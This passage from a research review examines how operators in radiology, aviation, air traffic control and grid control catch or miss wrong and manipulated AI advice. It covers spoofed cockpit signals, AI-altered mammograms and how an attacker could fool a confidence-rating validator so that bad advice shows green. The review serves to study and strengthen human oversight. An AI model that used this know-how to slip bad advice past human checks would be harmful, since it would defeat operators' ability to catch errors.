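Their explanation is that people with no reason to care about the answer don't check it. If so, the online workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment are a poor guide to how often a grid operator would accept a wrong recommendation. But the studies that found no bias don't prove that experts are safe from it, since a small study can easily miss a real effect. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment are also hard to fit into this pattern, because they were experts on a familiar task and still followed wrong suggestions most of the time. This may be partly because no patient depended on their ratings.

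In the Swedish MASAI trial, patients depended on the results. Researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Sánchez reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

The final results, from 2026, also count cancers found between screenings, many of which the screening had presumably missed. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer, so screening with AI caught more cancers without raising the rate of false alarms.

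This is compatible with the eye-tracking study. Suppose an AI flags 90% of cancers and misses 10%, and that readers become 32 percentage points less likely to find the missed ones. Across all cancers, the loss is

10% × 32 = 3.2 percentage points

The programme finds more cancers overall if readers find at least 3.6 percentage points more of the cancers that the AI flags. An AI can therefore improve screening overall even if radiologists catch few of the cancers it misses. The MASAI figures compare two ways of screening, so they don't show how often radiologists catch those missed cancers.

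AI prompts have also helped in colonoscopy. In a trial with 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, physicians found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and 40.4% when they didn't. Sánchez suggests that such prompts work well because physicians can easily check them by looking at the spot the AI marks. Checking a fluent diagnosis takes much of the reasoning needed to make one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the grid example, where checking a line loading is much quicker than judging whether opening the breaker is the best remedy.

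### Rejecting sound advice

Operators can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice. In one simulation, researchers recorded how 16 air traffic controllers resolved conflicts between aircraft. They later showed each controller their own solutions, disguised as advice from an automated system. The controllers rejected 25% of them.

In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (2015), Westin, Borst and Hilburn studied 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, to look for the reasons for these rejections. One possibility was that controllers don't always solve a problem the same way. Ten of the 14 solved the same conflict consistently, by at least one measure, in all four repetitions, and the other four did so in three. A controller who prefers a different solution one time in four might reject a quarter of the replays without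 distrusting automation.

The controllers may also have been biased against machines, or may not have understood the advice on the display. In questionnaires, they favoured a human adviser over an automated one and said that a more detailed display helped them see why the system had suggested a solution. But the more detailed display made little difference to what they did in the simulation. Only five experienced controllers took part in the comparison of human and automated advisers, so the study was too small to settle the question.

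*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, describes a later simulation with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. It reports that controllers responded better to an AI's advice when the distance it left between aircraft was closer to the margin they preferred. The controllers could also adjust the advice, for instance by changing a heading by five degrees, which is often more sensible than accepting or rejecting it whole.

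Physicians may reject sound advice too. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases with or without access to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Their median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that some physicians dismissed correct advice that contradicted their first impression, or asked the model poor questions, but they didn't measure either.

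Distrust can be useful when an AI makes many errors. Beck and colleagues surveyed participants' attitudes to AI a week before their experiment, and these predicted performance better than age or other demographic factors did. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, while those who favoured automation accepted more wrong suggestions. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so the sceptics may have been more careful people. Scepticism would also help less with an AI that was almost always right, because there would be few errors to catch and many sound suggestions to wrongly reject.

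Suppose the grid operator rejects 12 of the 20 wrong recommendations in a year and 25% of the 980 sound ones. The operator then turns down 245 sound recommendations to stop 12 wrong ones. The harm from rejecting sound advice depends on what the operator does instead. The controllers in the 2015 study knew that all the advice would resolve the conflict and that they were free to find a better solution, so a rejection did little harm. If the grid operator rejects sound advice at 14:03 and finds another remedy by 14:10, there is also little harm. If the operator rejects it at 14:14, a minute before the Last Time To Decide, the utility will probably lose line A.

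### From the laboratory to rare errors in service

Laboratory studies contain far more AI errors than operators normally see. The AI gave wrong suggestions for 30% of the main set of mammograms in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment and for half of the cases in one group of Qazi and colleagues' trial. With only a few dozen participants, researchers need many errors to measure their effect. Sánchez therefore treats the mammography results as evidence that radiologists are susceptible to bad advice, not as an estimate of how much harm such advice does in practice.

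The harm depends heavily on how often the AI errs. The next table applies the accuracy figures from Dratsch and colleagues to an AI that makes fewer errors, assuming radiologists would respond to each suggestion as they did in the experiment.

| Share of suggestions that are wrong | Correct ratings overall, inexperienced | Correct ratings overall, very experienced |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 61.7% | 71.3% |
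| 10% | 73.7% | 78.6% |
| 2% | 78.5% | 81.6% |

When the AI is wrong 2% of the time, inexperienced readers are only about one percentage point less accurate than they would be with an AI that is never wrong, even though they still give the wrong rating in four out of five cases with a bad suggestion. That may be acceptable when each error has limited consequences, but it is much less reassuring if one error could black out a city.

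The assumption behind the table could be wrong in either direction. Radiologists who see 12 wrong suggestions among 40 have more reason to be suspicious than those who see one a month, so the catch rate in service could be lower than in the experiment. It could also be higher, because radiologists at work know that a patient depends on them and can often ask a colleague or look up earlier images. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than the ones an AI makes by itself.

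The comparisons within an experiment probably carry over to a control room better than the percentages do. Experience probably helps there too, and extra work probably discourages corrections, even if these effects differ in size.

To measure its operators' catch rate in service, a utility would need to know about the errors that nobody caught. Breast screening programmes can identify many of their missed cancers because these are often found before the next appointment. On the grid, an overload would expose some bad recommendations. But if the AI advised an unnecessary power cut, no line would overload and the utility might never learn of the mistake.

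Even with a complete record, the utility would need many years to measure the catch rate precisely. If the AI made only 20 errors in a year and operators caught 60% of them, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. Narrowing that range to five percentage points either side of the estimate would take about 370 errors, or more than 18 years at the same error rate, and the utility would surely have replaced the AI by then.

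Counting how often operators reject advice is much easier than measuring how often they catch errors, but the rejection rate is hard to interpret. Sánchez notes that a rate near zero may mean people approve everything without looking, or that the AI is accurate and the cases are simple. A high rate may reflect careful checking or exhaustion from too many alerts. In the grid calculation, the operator rejects 257 recommendations a year, and fewer than 5% of those rejections stop an error.

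Operators may also fail to notice that a system performs badly overall. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Clinicians had been using it without recognising this. Each saw one alert at a time, and a single false alarm or missed case is little evidence of the system's overall accuracy.

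A catch rate can change as people get used to an AI. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, whose clinics had introduced AI for some colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before the change, and in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI in the three months after. The study wasn't randomised, so differences between the patients or the seasons could explain part of the drop. If the endoscopists lost some skill, they would also have become worse at noticing what the AI missed. If so, a utility that tested its operators in the AI's first month would need to test them again later.

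## How often operators notice deliberate manipulation

Very little direct evidence shows how often operators notice that somebody has manipulated an AI's advice. In most experiments with trained professionals, researchers falsified a conventional instrument or a medical image instead. The trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan comes closest, because the researchers planted errors in the AI's advice. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in an estimated 62% of those cases, but a physician could get the diagnosis right without suspecting any tampering. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) found that persuasive explanations kept the public's trust in wrong answers almost as high as their trust in right ones.

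Each of the other experiments resembles part of the problem. A cockpit collision alert recommends a manoeuvre to the pilot, much as the grid assistant recommends a switching step, except that the pilot isn't free to refuse. False landing guidance, like the false reading for line B, is a plausible value that arrives without an alarm. A falsified X-ray is bad input that both a radiologist and an AI would read.

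The results also depend on what counts as noticing. A pilot may realise that a reading is wrong without suspecting an attack, or may respond safely by following the procedure for an alarm without realising that the reading is wrong.

### Staying safe without recognising the attack

Eight airline crews flew through five simulated cyberattacks in a single session. None understood that they were under attack, though none endangered the flight. The French and Israeli aviation authorities ran the experiment with Israel's cyber directorate and an airline (Eymoz, Geslain and colleagues, 2023, *Détermination du Besoin de Formation à la Cybersécurité pour les Pilotes*).

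The two-pilot crews thought they were in an ordinary training session in a Boeing 737 simulator. On the way from Lyon to Bergamo, a controller reported an altitude that differed from their instruments, a text message gave a false weight for the aircraft, and the fuel readings began to rise. During the approach, the satellite position drifted until it set off an alarm. On the next approach, a false terrain alarm sounded when the runway was in sight.

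The crews compared their instruments and asked controllers for help. They handled the last two events correctly because each came with an alarm and a procedure that works whatever the cause. Some crews had studied a computer module on cyber threats just before the flight, but only one of them mentioned cybersecurity, and only once. No crew suggested an attack as the cause in the debriefings either.

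Eight crews are too few for a precise estimate. If a third of all crews would recognise such attacks, a group of eight would still contain none about 4% of the time. The organisers also avoided extreme scenarios, so the crews might not perform as safely in worse ones.

Smith and colleagues had earlier tested 30 Airbus pilots. The pilots did not know which systems would be affected or when, but they knew the study was about cyberattacks, so the researchers describe their reactions as a "best case". Other conditions were harder than usual, because each pilot flew alone and used generic controls connected to two gaming computers. After a practice flight, each pilot made three flights, each with a different attack.

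On one of these flights, the landing guidance led to a point too far along the runway, on a path about 107 metres above the correct one. The instruments looked normal and no alarm sounded, but all 30 pilots noticed a problem. On the first approach, 26 aborted the landing, and the other four corrected their height by eye and landed.

The pilots who aborted did so at an average of 930 feet above the ground, with little more than a minute left before touchdown. Many said everything had seemed fine until they saw the lights beside the runway. These lights show two red and two white when an aircraft is on the correct path, and four white when it is too high. They don't depend on the radio guidance, so the false signal could not affect them. In thicker cloud, the pilots would have seen the lights later or not at all.

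The 26 pilots then differed in what they still trusted. Eight kept using the left-right guidance from the same landing system, nine switched to satellite navigation, six flew by eye, and three used radar or a radio beacon. All these choices worked because only the vertical guidance was false. If the attack had affected both parts of the system, the eight who kept using it would have followed false guidance.

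### Obeying false alarms, then switching them off

The false collision alerts caused the pilots more trouble, even though most recognised them as false. The collision avoidance system, TCAS, repeatedly issued instructions to climb or descend to avoid aircraft that did not exist. The pilots followed an average of 4.5 of these instructions before reducing the system's sensitivity, which stopped the instructions but kept the alerts about nearby traffic. Of the 30 pilots, 26 reduced the sensitivity, and 11 of those eventually put the system on standby, which turns it off.

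The pilots had good reasons to be suspicious. Air traffic control couldn't see the supposed aircraft, which moved oddly, and several pilots said they normally receive at most one such instruction a year. But obeying a false alert only wastes fuel and causes discomfort, while ignoring a real one can cause a collision, so it may be sensible to obey several alerts that are probably false.

Three pilots thought the alerts were false but left the system fully on throughout because they considered turning it down riskier. Six made extra manoeuvres of their own to avoid the imaginary traffic, and two flew back to the departure airport. Participants said there is no checklist for false collision alerts, so each had to weigh the distraction against the loss of protection. Afterwards, 28 of the 30 said the attack had made, or might have made, the flight less safe.

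Twenty of the 30 pilots aborted the first approach when the false terrain alarm sounded. The pull-up warning came at about 500 feet above the ground, and most of those who aborted did so before descending another 100 feet. They described aborting as an automatic response. Of the ten who landed, seven had identified the alarm as false, and five of those said the good weather had allowed them to ignore it.

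At most a third of the pilots caught the error, if catching it means ignoring the first alarm. That definition makes the catch rate a poor measure of safety, because it counts the 20 pilots who climbed away as failures. They also acted well, since they had only seconds to decide and couldn't be sure that the alarm was false.

Before the second approach, 11 of the 20 switched the terrain alarm off. Eight landed while it sounded, and one aborted again, then switched it off for a third approach. The 12 who switched it off had recognised a false signal, but they would no longer have been warned of a real hill. That mattered little at this airport, where the ground was flat and the pilots knew their position, but it would matter more in the mountains.

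If an attacker made the grid assistant raise constant false warnings, an operator might likewise silence it, and would then miss a correct warning about line C.

### False readings without an alarm

The crews in Eymoz and colleagues' experiment coped worst with the false fuel readings, which rose until they showed 400 kilograms too much in each wing tank. Pilots have a checklist for losing fuel but none for gaining it, and the crews did not identify the problem. A crew that had to divert could rely on fuel that wasn't there. Like the fuel readings, the false reading for line B is dangerous because it makes the situation look better than it is and so gives the operator no reason to investigate.

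Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, tested 30 student pilots on false navigation data that did not trigger an alarm. Each made three flights in a simulated light aircraft:

- On a flight to an airport in Fort Myers, Florida, false distances and headings drew the pilot towards a different airport nearby. A map on a second screen still showed the true position, because the simulator couldn't falsify it.
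- On an approach to Tampa in poor visibility, a false heading led towards the parallel runway, and the main display showed too high a speed.
- Soon after take-off from Daytona Beach, the displayed speed fell to zero, which a pilot could mistake for engine trouble. On this flight and the previous one, a separate airspeed gauge and the engine instruments remained correct.

All the participants seemed to assume at first that an instrument had failed. Durieux and colleagues don't report how many eventually recognised the signals as false. They rated each flight as a success, a failure or a danger, such as a near stall, but don't give the totals for each rating either. They report that outcomes varied with experience (p = 0.005), and that more experienced students were more likely to call for help by radio when unsure.

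Beginners took an average of 52 seconds to respond, intermediate students 47 seconds and advanced students 42 seconds. This pattern is plausible, but the published test of it is unreliable. Its result, F = 221.90, is exactly what comes from comparing the level numbers 1, 2 and 3 with the three average times, which doesn't show whether experience matters. Even if the ten-second difference is real, it would matter far less to a grid operator with fourteen minutes to respond than to a pilot whose aircraft is about to stall.

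The students spent about 71% of their viewing time on the main flight data, though a researcher measured this with a stopwatch, not an eye tracker. On the Fort Myers flight, they needed to compare that data with the map. One analyst noted behaviour that might indicate biases. Signs of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's first idea, were about equally common at every level of experience, while signs of overconfidence were rarer among advanced students. The researchers had not validated these measures and say the results don't establish that any bias was present.

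The simulation was unrealistic in ways that could have made the task easier or harder. The correct map made the first attack easier to detect, but the pilots had no controller to warn them that they were off course. Aircraft also normally measure airspeed from air pressure, not satellite signals, so the second and third flights provide more evidence about how pilots handle a false speed display than about satellite navigation.

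### What a warning changes

Only one of the cockpit experiments, *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?* (Gontar, Homans and colleagues, 2018), varied whether pilots received a warning during the flight. The researchers told participants that the study was about cockpit design. The pilots had to fly towards a radio beacon near Munich and turn 3.8 nautical miles before it. For ten of the 21 pilots in the analysis, the instrument needle swung round too early, as if they had already passed the beacon. The other 11 had a working beacon.

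Each pilot flew the approach once with a warning from air traffic control and once without. The controller said the aircraft "could be under a cyber-attack" and that no further radio contact was allowed. After the warning, the pilots knew something might be wrong but not which instrument to doubt.

| | Correct turn with a warning | Correct turn without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| False beacon signal | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
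| Working beacon | 8 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

The warning seemed to help when the attack was real and to cause mistakes when it wasn't. Across both groups, 15 of the 21 pilots turned correctly with the warning, and 15 did so without it. The differences within each group were not statistically significant, and with so few pilots they could easily be due to chance.

Suppose, though, that the pattern is real and that all mistakes are equally serious. A true warning then raises the share of correct decisions by 30 percentage points, and a false one lowers it by about 27. If p is the share of warnings that are true, warning people is worthwhile when

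p × 30 > (1 − p) × 27

which requires just under half of the warnings to be true. In the earlier grid calculation, only 12 of the validator's 61 warnings were correct. At that rate, 100 vague warnings would lead to about six extra correct decisions and 22 extra mistakes. A warning that named the doubtful reading would probably do less harm, because the operator could check that reading and then carry on.

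The 4 out of 10 figure is not a good estimate of how often pilots would resist an attack, because Gontar and colleagues deliberately made the task hard enough that about half of them would fail. Each pilot given a false signal also encountered it twice, so some may have done better the second time because they had seen it before.

The attack also affected how the pilots flew. Without a warning, those with a false signal spent 35% of their viewing time on the basic flying instruments, such as speed and altitude, compared with 60% for those with a working beacon. They also rated their workload at 49 out of 100, compared with 24. The attack may not explain the whole difference, because the two groups averaged about 6,060 and 950 flying hours. But an operator investigating a strange reading has less attention for everything else, such as line C.

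Pilots whose beacon was working rated their workload at 37 when they received a false warning, compared with 24 when they received none. Among pilots under attack, a true warning lowered the rating from 49 to 42. Gontar and colleagues suggest that the true warning helped by explaining the strange reading. A single false warning didn't noticeably reduce trust in the aircraft's systems, though repeated ones might.

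### Fake and altered medical images

The X-ray study by Tordjman and colleagues, which RSNA announced in March 2026, also compared people before and after they knew about the deception. Seventeen radiologists from six countries first rated the technical quality of a mixture of real X-rays and fakes made with ChatGPT. The researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, and seven of the 17 (41%) said that some images were AI-generated. The 41% is the share of radiologists who noticed fakes, but several news reports confused it with the share of fakes detected.

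Once they knew that some images were fake, the radiologists sorted real from fake with an average accuracy of 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. The earlier figure of 41% is the share of radiologists who noticed anything, while the 75% is the share of images they judged correctly, so the difference between the two doesn't measure the benefit of the warning.

Individual radiologists' accuracy ranged from 58% to 92% on the ChatGPT images and from 62% to 78% on a second set, chest X-rays generated by a model built for that purpose. Years of experience made no difference, although specialists in bones, joints and muscles did better than others. The experience that helps radiologists reject a wrong AI suggestion may therefore not help them recognise a fake image.

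The radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate on both real and fake images, according to JUCM, the site of the *Journal of Urgent Care Medicine*. If somebody files a fake image of a fracture under a healthy patient's name, a radiologist who reads it correctly will still reach the wrong conclusion about that patient.

An accuracy of 75% would be of little use in routine work, where fakes are presumably very rare. If ten of every 10,000 X-rays were fake and a radiologist judged 75% of both real and fake images correctly, the radiologist would catch seven or eight fakes and wrongly flag about 2,500 real images. No hospital could investigate that many, which is a strong argument for having the equipment sign images at capture.

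A partly altered image can be harder to detect than a wholly fabricated one, because most of it is genuine. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) used an AI to add signs of cancer to normal mammograms and remove them from cancerous ones. Five breast-imaging radiologists then judged whether each of 436 images, half of them altered, was real. They identified 46% of the altered images on average, with individual scores ranging from 29% to 71%.

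One reader recognised every real image but caught only 35% of the altered ones. The reader who caught the most altered images (71%) also recognised 94% of the real ones, so a high catch rate didn't always mean many false alarms. The two readers who spent the most time on the images were the least accurate overall.

The researchers then showed the radiologists 100 real mammograms beside their altered versions, with a third picture marking the differences but no further explanation. On a new set of images, two readers' detection rates for altered images rose by 14 and 16 percentage points, two stayed about the same, and the least experienced reader's fell by 17 points. The average rate across all five rose only from 46% to 49%, while the share of real images they correctly identified as real fell from 83% to 78%. This training was very basic, so better training might do more.

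The alterations also misled a diagnostic AI, which misclassified 69% of the altered versions of images it had originally classified correctly. It was wrong in 42 of the 44 cases where the alteration removed a cancer. A radiologist who doesn't notice such an alteration can't use this AI as an independent check, because it analyzes the same image with the cancer removed.

The AI is now outdated, and the readers judged only whether the images were real, not whether the patient had cancer. They also saw the images at reduced resolution and knew that some might be fake. In a clinic, a radiologist wouldn't normally be looking for fakes but could compare the mammogram with the patient's earlier ones.

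### Time, independent cues and a procedure for doubt

People did best when they had an independent cue and a safe procedure for acting on it.

| False information | Did people expect it? | Independent cue | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing guidance (Smith and colleagues) | They knew the topic | Runway lights | Abort and try again | All 30 noticed a problem |
| Collision alerts (Smith and colleagues) | They knew the topic | Controllers saw no other aircraft | None for false alerts | 26 of 30 reduced the sensitivity |
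| Fuel gauges (Eymoz and colleagues) | No | Fuel loaded minus fuel burned | None for excess fuel | The crews did not identify the problem |
| Radio beacon (Gontar and colleagues) | Only with a warning | Other beacons | None | 7 of 10 turned correctly with a warning, 4 of 10 without |
| Altered mammograms (Zhou and colleagues) | They knew some might be fake | None | None | Readers caught 29% to 71% |

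The five tests differ in too many other ways to show how much each condition contributes. Only the beacon experiment changed one condition while keeping the task the same. Expecting an attack doesn't seem to be enough to detect it reliably, since the mammogram readers were looking for fakes and still missed about half of them.

Extra time seems to help operators only if they have a second source to check. The pilots on the false landing path had about a minute, which was enough because they could check the path with a glance at the runway lights. The mammogram readers could take as long as they thought reasonable, but they had no second image of the same patient to compare. The grid operator's fourteen minutes help only if line B has a second meter to consult.

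People must also think to use the cue. Airline crews can work out how much fuel should be left by subtracting what the engines have burned from what was loaded, but they have little reason to do so when the gauge shows plenty. The runway lights were easier to use because the pilots were already looking towards the runway to land.

A procedure helps most when it is safe whether or not the suspicion of manipulation is correct. A pilot with enough fuel can abort a landing and try again, losing only some time if the guidance was sound. The grid operator can't just reject the advice and wait, so he or she needs another way to respond as well as a reason to doubt the advice.

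An attacker who knows the procedure can also exploit it. The false terrain alarm led most pilots to abort a safe approach, as they were trained to do. If a utility told its operators to reject the AI's advice whenever two meters disagreed, an attacker could block good advice by falsifying either meter's reading.

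## Ways to strengthen the human check

Operators can't investigate every recommendation. Some remedies direct operators' attention to the doubtful ones, and others make each check more informative. All of them require time or money, and a few make people more likely to accept the errors that remain.

### Showing the operator a rating

A validator can pass on doubtful advice with a rating, so that the operator knows what to check more closely. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial they posted in June 2026 as a follow-up to their trial of 44 physicians.

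In the new trial, 72 physicians with training in AI worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The second group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour. Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit is probably real but could be small.

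The trial's registry entry, reproduced on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, sets out the planned colour rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each give a confidence score for the recommendation, and the average determines the colour. Red means the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange means it is above that level but below 100%, and green means all three scores are 100%.

The 7.6-point gain is an average over all six cases. If the ratings helped only with the three flawed recommendations, the gain on those was about 15 points. The physicians saw the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so part of the gain may have come from a reminder that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

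The trial wasn't designed to show what happens when the rating is wrong, because the researchers planted errors in the advice but not in the ratings. Under the registered rules, a false green should be rare. Orange is less informative, because an average can hide one model's low rating. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80% and the three models give 95%, 95% and 60%. The average is 83%, so the physician sees orange and not the 60%. Showing the lowest rating as well would reveal the disagreement.

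GPT-5.1 was also rating advice from a model in its own family. This probably mattered little in the trial, where the researchers had written the errors. In a hospital, the errors would come from the advising model, and language models often make the same mistakes, so the ratings may work less well in practice than in the trial.

A rough calculation for the grid shows how much the wrong ratings matter. Suppose the validator marks 12 of the year's 20 wrong recommendations red and the other eight green. The operator, who would reject 60% of wrong recommendations without a rating, now rejects 90% of the red ones and 30% of the green ones:

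12 × 90% + 8 × 30% = 13.2

That is barely more than the 12 the operator caught before. If the operator trusted green ratings so much that they rejected only 15% of those eight, the benefit would disappear. An attacker who falsified the data behind both the advice and the rating could make every manipulated recommendation green, and the operator would then catch 30% of them instead of 60%.

The utility could remove the green light and show only warnings. Operators might still start to treat the absence of a warning as approval, but the screen would at least not encourage them to.

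### Judging before seeing the advice

Another way to limit the AI's influence is to ask for the operator's view before the display shows the recommendation. At 14:01 the grid display could show that line A is overloaded and prompt the operator for a remedy, or just for a list of the lines closest to their limits, which should include line C. If the operator's remedy differed from the AI's, that would be a reason to check both.

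This should weaken anchoring. But people who rely less on the AI can reject more of its sound advice without catching more of its errors. The physicians in Yu and colleagues' study of blood diseases all gave a diagnosis before they saw the AI's list, so the study had no comparison group for measuring the effect of diagnosing first.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) gives an idea of how much there is to gain from making advice visible from the start. In the study, 13 Spanish family physicians conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some randomly chosen consultations, an AI assistant displayed possible diagnoses throughout. In the others, it generated them without showing them to the physician.

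When the AI's leading suggestions were wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched one of them in 55.8% of consultations with the suggestions on screen and in 38.8% without. The difference of 17 percentage points could be due to chance (p = 0.09). If the difference is real, it is roughly the largest reduction in these errors that physicians could have achieved by recording their own diagnosis before seeing the suggestions. Physicians often made the AI's mistake even without seeing its suggestions. Recording their diagnosis first wouldn't have exposed those errors, and the agreement with the AI might have made everyone more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

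The same suggestions also helped physicians, who had the right diagnosis among their final three in 74.6% of consultations with the AI and 62.3% without it. People who commit to an answer first may lose part of this benefit. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which diagnostic suggestions helped physicians who had not yet formed a hypothesis but did little for those who had.

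Working out an independent remedy also takes time. An operator who spends four minutes on it still has ten left before the Last Time To Decide, but for the reserve power plant, the operator has only four minutes in total. A utility could ask for a first view only when the deadline allows it.

### Explanations that help people check, or persuade them

An explanation helps an operator verify advice if it contains something the operator can check. An operator can compare "Line B now carries 247 MW" with a meter, but has nothing to look up for "This is the usual remedy for such an overload", which may be just as convincing. Even a good explanation does not show that the data is right, because the AI can reason consistently from a false reading and choose the wrong breaker. Spitzer and colleagues add that a language model's explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

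In their own experiment, they gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI, and the other three each received GPT-4's advice in a different format.

| Format of the advice | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Share who followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
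| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the first one listed | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Radiologists were most accurate when they saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that this reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the AI's errors. Their figures support that conclusion only when the reasoning is compared with the list of five diagnoses. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a bare answer. The figures for wrong advice are also rough, because GPT-4 got only four of the 20 cases wrong when it reasoned step by step, and these were not necessarily the cases it got wrong in the other formats.

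Part of the gain came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it had to reason. The reasoning still had an advantage in one analysis that adjusted for this. It had no significant advantage in a second analysis, which included only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format. The researchers point out that this analysis leaves out the cases where the format made the most difference.

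Overall accuracy doesn't show whether an explanation helped people check the AI's advice or only persuaded them to accept it. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups of radiologists, so anything that made them agree with it more often would have raised their scores. The test is what people do when the AI is wrong, and in those cases its reasoning made little difference.

The list of five did surprisingly badly, given that physicians are trained to consider several diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list looks complete, so people choose from it and stop thinking about what it leaves out. The physicians in Yu and colleagues' study had the same trouble when the AI's list of ten omitted the right disease. A grid assistant that offered five remedies might likewise discourage the operator from considering others.

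An AI can also argue against its own answer. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) gave 192 people recruited online four hard questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the AI's initial answer was right for three of the four. Half of the participants read the AI's arguments for both answers before they questioned it in a chat.

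These participants were less easily swayed. On average, the odds they gave to the AI's answer rose about threefold, compared with fivefold in the other group. They were also more accurate when the AI was wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, a difference that could be due to chance, and neither group beat the AI's 75%. However, the participants who read both sides gave probabilities that were further from the truth than the other group's, because they doubted an AI that was usually right.

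### Independent information and confirmation bias

An AI's explanation comes from the same system that staff are trying to check. CISA and its partners recommend training staff to consult other sources too, which for line B could be the meter at the far end or a report from a field crew. The runway lights were such a source for the pilots on the false landing path, but no pilots flew the same approach without the lights, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the lights helped.

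People with other information don't necessarily use it to test the advice. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, they estimated the probability of each answer, read GPT-4's answer, and then searched the web for about 20 minutes without using AI. The freelancers knew GPT-4 was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on 75% of the questions.

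After researching the question, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias. Someone who finds support for one of the many claims in a long answer may become surer of its conclusion. The pattern persisted in a second wave of participants, who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Their final accuracy was 74%, slightly lower than if they had always agreed with GPT-4.

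These participants had all recorded their own estimates first, and this didn't protect them. But they knew little about the subjects, so their first estimates were probably close to guesses. An experienced grid operator would have a firmer view to defend.

Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, but two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. These results show that a determined person could find most of the answers, but the group is too small to show that the AI held anyone back.

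Half of the 106 people also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The list didn't help, and in the first wave people who had it did slightly worse. Experts judged only about 40% of the questions likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. An operator who needs a checklist for testing the AI should probably get it from an engineer.

Physicians can also overlook evidence that contradicts an AI. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 physicians to decide which of 60 fictitious patients should receive a new drug. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered,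 but they generally trusted the labels anyway. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect, and the physicians failed to notice that either.

Acting on a label can produce evidence that seems to confirm it. Suppose a physician treats 25 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 15 of the 30 others:

Highly sensitive: 25 × 70% + 5 × 20% = 18.5 recoveries

Less sensitive: 15 × 70% + 15 × 20% = 13.5 recoveries

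The first group appears to do better, but only because more of its patients received the drug. To notice this, the physician would have to keep track of four recovery rates across 60 patients, which software could do easily. Similarly, a utility could have a program compare the AI's forecasts with the loadings that followed and show operators the result.

For a single recommendation, it may help to decide in advance which reading would count against it. Opening the breaker adds 105 MW to line B, which can carry 400 MW, so the step is safe only if line B now carries less than 295 MW. An operator who works this out first and then sees 327 MW on the far-end meter rejects the advice. Without that threshold, the operator might notice only that line B is below its limit. Recchia and colleagues cite older research in which considering the opposite conclusion reduced confirmation bias, but neither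 of their experiments tested such a threshold.

### Training and planted errors

Training has a mixed record. Physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on language models still followed planted errors, and a short lesson on altered mammograms barely changed the number that radiologists detected. One difficulty is that training does not change how rarely the errors occur at work.

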